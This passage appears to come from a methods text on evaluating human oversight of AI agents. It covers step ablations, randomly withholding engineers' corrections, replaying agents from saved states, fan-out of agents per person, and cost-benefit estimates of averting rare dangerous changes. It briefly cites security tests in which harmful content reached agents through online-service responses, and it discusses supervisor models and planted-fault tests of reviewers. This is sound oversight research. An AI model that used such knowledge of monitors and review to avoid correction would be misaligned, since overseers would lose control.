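A third arm, given irrelevant text as long as the method instructions, would help separate the effect of the method from the distraction of a longer prompt.

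### Finding the harmful instruction

When a whole procedure does harm, the company can look for the step responsible by adding each step on its own to the goal-only condition, with a separate arm for each. If all six payment steps together lower performance by 8 points and the second retry alone lowers it by 7, the retry is probably the main cause.

Testing each step on its own can miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. For example, "If it still fails, add a second retry" means little unless the agent has just run the test. The company should therefore also test the full procedure with one step removed at a time. If removing the second retry recovers most of the lost success, there is much stronger evidence that this step contributes to the harm. The company should also check the logs for how often the agent reached that step, since an instruction that never applied is unlikely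 to explain the result.

If the company tests six steps separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%, assuming the tests are independent and none of the steps matters. The company can guard against this by retesting the suspected step on new tasks.

Testing 200 tasks in every arm takes 2,800 runs, because there are 14 arms: the goal-only arm, the full procedure, six arms with one step added and six with one step removed. Switching each step on or off at random in every run requires fewer runs, because each run then provides information about all six steps.

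### Why records of interventions mislead

Even thousands of existing company logs can't reliably replace the experiment. As the earlier example of smooth and troubled runs showed, interruptions can be more common in failed runs even when they help. Hard tasks also tend to produce longer runs, which give people more chances to interrupt.

Comparing only runs of similar length and difficulty removes part of the bias, but not all of it, because engineers also react to things the log doesn't measure, such as a plan that looks confused. The bias can also make interruptions look more helpful than they are. An engineer who interrupts only when the solution is obvious will have an excellent record, even if the agent was about to find the same solution.

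Reading the transcripts afterwards can't show whether human direction caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label assigned to a finished run can't separate the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. They examined a collection of security tests in which harmful content reached agents by different routes. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the tests they could classify used that route, so the first figure doesn't show that it is the main weakness. Likewise, if engineers interrupt 80% of all payment repairs, about 80% of the failed repairs will contain an interruption even if interruptions have no effect.

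### Withholding interventions at random

One remedy is to have the engineer write each message as usual, then have the software randomly deliver it or withhold it. The engineer wanted to step in during both groups of runs, so the two groups should have equally serious problems on average.

*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) describes a design of this kind for AI agents. At every eligible point in a run, the software intervenes with a known probability (one-half in the experiments), for example by sending a proposed action for review instead of letting it go ahead. Randomising many times within each run lets researchers estimate when interventions help, as well as whether they help on average.

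The estimated effect of an early intervention includes whatever the intervention changes later. If an engineer's first correction confuses the agent and leads to three more corrections, the confusion and the later corrections are part of the first correction's effect. The estimate could therefore be different in a company where people intervene much more often than they did in the experiment.

Companies may be unwilling to withhold half of their engineers' corrections. Withholding fewer is safer but gives a less precise estimate. With 400 occasions and success rates near 50%, withholding half gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10 percentage points on either side. Withholding one in ten widens it to about 16 points on either side.

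Randomly withholding instructions is suitable only where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. The shop could withhold "raise the time limit" while the agent works on a test copy of the code, but it shouldn't withhold "stop, you are about to refund every customer".

### Restarting from a saved state

The other remedy is to save the agent's state just before an intervention and continue from there both with and without the intervention. Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in *ReplayRCA*, using the simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. They collected 62 runs in which small models had failed for reasons that persisted when the models tried again.

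Thirteen other models read the record of each failure and proposed one replacement action. The software restored the state just before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue by itself five times. For comparison, it restarted the agent five times with its original action.

The comparison matters because agents can recover without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. An overseer who restarted a run and gave the agent advice might take credit for a recovery that would have happened without the advice.

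The best model's replacements raised success by 51 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), but none of the differences between the 13 models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Replacing an action can help a weak agent succeed, but a bad replacement can make it do worse. In one run about refunds for late delivery, most of the models corrected the final e-mail to the customer. Several of these corrections led to success in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the original e-mail. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed in all five continuations. The agent's original refund had led to success in three of five.

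Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they happened. Each supervisor saw every irreversible action before the agent took it and could replace one action per run. Even after deducting 5 points for every interruption, the researchers found that the supervisors improved success by 18 to 29 points over 87 runs.

Those gains would be much smaller in ordinary work, because 62 of the 87 runs were heading for failure. The best supervisor raised success by 45.5 points on failing runs and 0.8 points on the others, and it interrupted 95% and 8% of them respectively. If only one run in ten were heading for failure, the same figures would give

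0.1 × 45.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 5 × (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.08) ≈ 4.4 points

Explaining a failure afterwards may also be easier than preventing it. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, improved the failing runs by 45 points when it was told they had failed, but by only 31 points when it supervised them live. Companies that judge their engineers' corrections by reviewing old failures may therefore overestimate how well the engineers would correct a run in progress.

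The interveners in these experiments were all models, though the same procedure would work with people. Failures worth correcting also become harder to find as agents improve. When Canale and Soulis ran a stronger agent three times on each of 70 tasks, only three failures persisted on further attempts. When restarted without correction, the agent recovered from those three between 60% and 80% of the time.

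### Is the restored state really the same?

Restarting from a saved state is a fair test of the original run only if the software saves everything that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

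The saved files were identical, but they left out the position of the random number generator, so different tool calls failed after the restart. Saving that position too removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final score, but the test used a fixed program and no language model, so it doesn't show how much such errors would matter for a real agent. It does show that comparing restored copies with each other isn't enough without also comparing them with the original run.

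A language model's choices also vary when the state is identical. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore treats the result of a restart as a range of outcomes. Its baseline is to have the same model choose again at the same step, with nothing else changed.

Restarts work best for coding and other computer tasks that software can reset. The shop can restore a test copy of its payment code, but it can't unsend an e-mail to a customer. Random withholding works when a task can't be reset, though each situation happens only once.

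### How many agents can one person handle?

Human time is often the largest cost of directing the method. Researchers who study teams of robots have measured it for more than 20 years. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time, a measure of the neglect tolerance mentioned earlier, as how long a robot can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring the robot back to its best performance.

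These two times determine fan-out, the number of agents one person can handle. While one agent works unattended, the person can attend to as many others as there are interaction times in one neglect time. Adding the original agent gives

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

An agent that works unattended for 25 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention gives a fan-out of 25/5 + 1 = 6. If the engineer directs the method so closely that the agent comes back after every 5 minutes of work, fan-out falls to 5/5 + 1 = 2. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) expresses the same relation as the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which is 5/30, or one-sixth, in the first case and one-half in the second.

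Six is an upper limit, because six agents would fill every minute of the engineer's day. Any irregularity would then make agents wait, as the queueing formula in the discussion of human attention shows. The fan-out formula also assumes that the agents' tasks are independent and that switching between them takes no time. If the engineer needs 3 minutes to remember what each agent was doing, every visit takes 8 minutes, and the two fan-outs fall to about 4.1 and 1.6.

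Neglect time is hard to measure from real use. Olsen and Goodrich point out that users who distrust a robot step in much sooner, so the time between their instructions partly reflects their trust. A researcher can instead leave an agent alone and record when its work stops being acceptable. Interaction time is even harder to measure because users spend much of it thinking. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, measure fan-out and how long the robots stay active, then calculate the human effort from those. By the formula above, an engineer who can keep four agents busy, each working unattended for 30 minutes, spends about 30 / (4 − 1) = 10 minutes on each interaction.

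Current coding agents seem to give fan-outs in this range. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes practitioners who run three to eight agents at once. Better software can raise the number. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports a controlled study with 16 participants in which an interface for planning and tracking parallel agents let people run more agents, complete more tasks and spend less effort keeping track. The interface did not measurably improve their sense of control, and some felt less familiar with the code.

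A high fan-out isn't valuable in itself. Olsen and Goodrich observe that a designer can lengthen a robot's neglect time just by slowing the robot down. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010), by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, people searching alone for simulated bombs each handled 3.5 robots and found 5 bombs, while people working in pairs each handled 2.2 robots and found 3.6 bombs. The difference in bombs found was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that lower fan-out doesn't always mean lower performance, though with only eight people working alone the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. A company should therefore count successful repairs per hour of human attention as well as the number of agents running.

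### Adding up the costs

These measurements can be combined into one cost per task. Suppose a successful repair is worth $100, so an 8-percentage-point drop in the success rate costs $8 per task. If each repair takes an hour, the goal-only agent needs two 5-minute visits from an engineer, while the closely directed agent needs six. The extra 20 minutes cost $20 if the engineer is paid $60 an hour. The closely directed agent also uses $1 more of computing, which brings the total cost of directing the method to $29 per task.

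Suppose also that the agent makes a dangerous change to the payment system in 0.5% of repairs, that each of these changes costs $10,000, and that close direction prevents 80% of them. Close direction then prevents, on average, 0.005 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $40 of harm per task.

| Effect of directing the method | Per task |
|---|---|
| Lost success | −$8 |
| Human time | −$20 |
| Computing | −$1 |
| Harm averted | +$40 |
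| Net benefit | +$11 |

Direction lowers the success rate here, but it is still worthwhile across the whole confidence interval for that drop. The drop costs between about $2 and $14, so the total cost stays below $40.

The value of the engineer's time matters more. Leaving that time aside, a goal-only repair is worth $70 in expected success minus $50 in expected harm, or $20. A directed repair is worth $62 minus $10 in expected harm and $1 of extra computing, or $51. But an hour of the engineer's attention covers six goal-only repairs, worth $120, or two directed ones, worth $102. If the shop has plenty of repairs waiting and can't hire another engineer, it does slightly better when the engineer specifies only the goal. The engineer's hour is then worth more than the $60 wage.

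Both calculations evaluate the method as a whole. If the final review prevents all $40 of harm and takes 5 minutes, the shop could keep the review and drop the other steps. The review's net benefit would be about $35, assuming it doesn't lower the success rate. An overseer should therefore compare a full procedure with both no direction and the best cheaper safeguard.

### Rare harms

The rate of dangerous changes is the most important number in the table and the least certain. If the true rate is 0.5%, 200 goal-only runs have about a 37% chance of containing no dangerous changes. If the company sees exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%. The harm averted could then be anywhere from $1 to $220 per task, even if the company knows the cost of each accident and the share of accidents that direction prevents.

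Running enough tasks to observe the benefit directly is expensive. Detecting a fall in the accident rate from 0.5% to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks in each arm. For rare disasters, the company would need about 300,000 runs without an accident just to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000.

It is more practical to measure the stages that lead to harm, some of which are common enough to test. The shop could plant 100 known faults in proposed changes and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 80, the true catch rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. The shop can combine that result with records of dangerous changes that reviewers stopped in time. But planted faults may be easier to notice than natural ones, and a reviewer who knows about the test may pay more attention than usual.

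Runs of the same agent can also share a weakness. If the model always mishandles a particular kind of refund, the shop can't learn about that danger from thousands of clean runs without such refunds, and the first busy day with them could produce hundreds of accidents. A new version of the model may have different weaknesses, so even a very long safe record is weaker evidence after an update.
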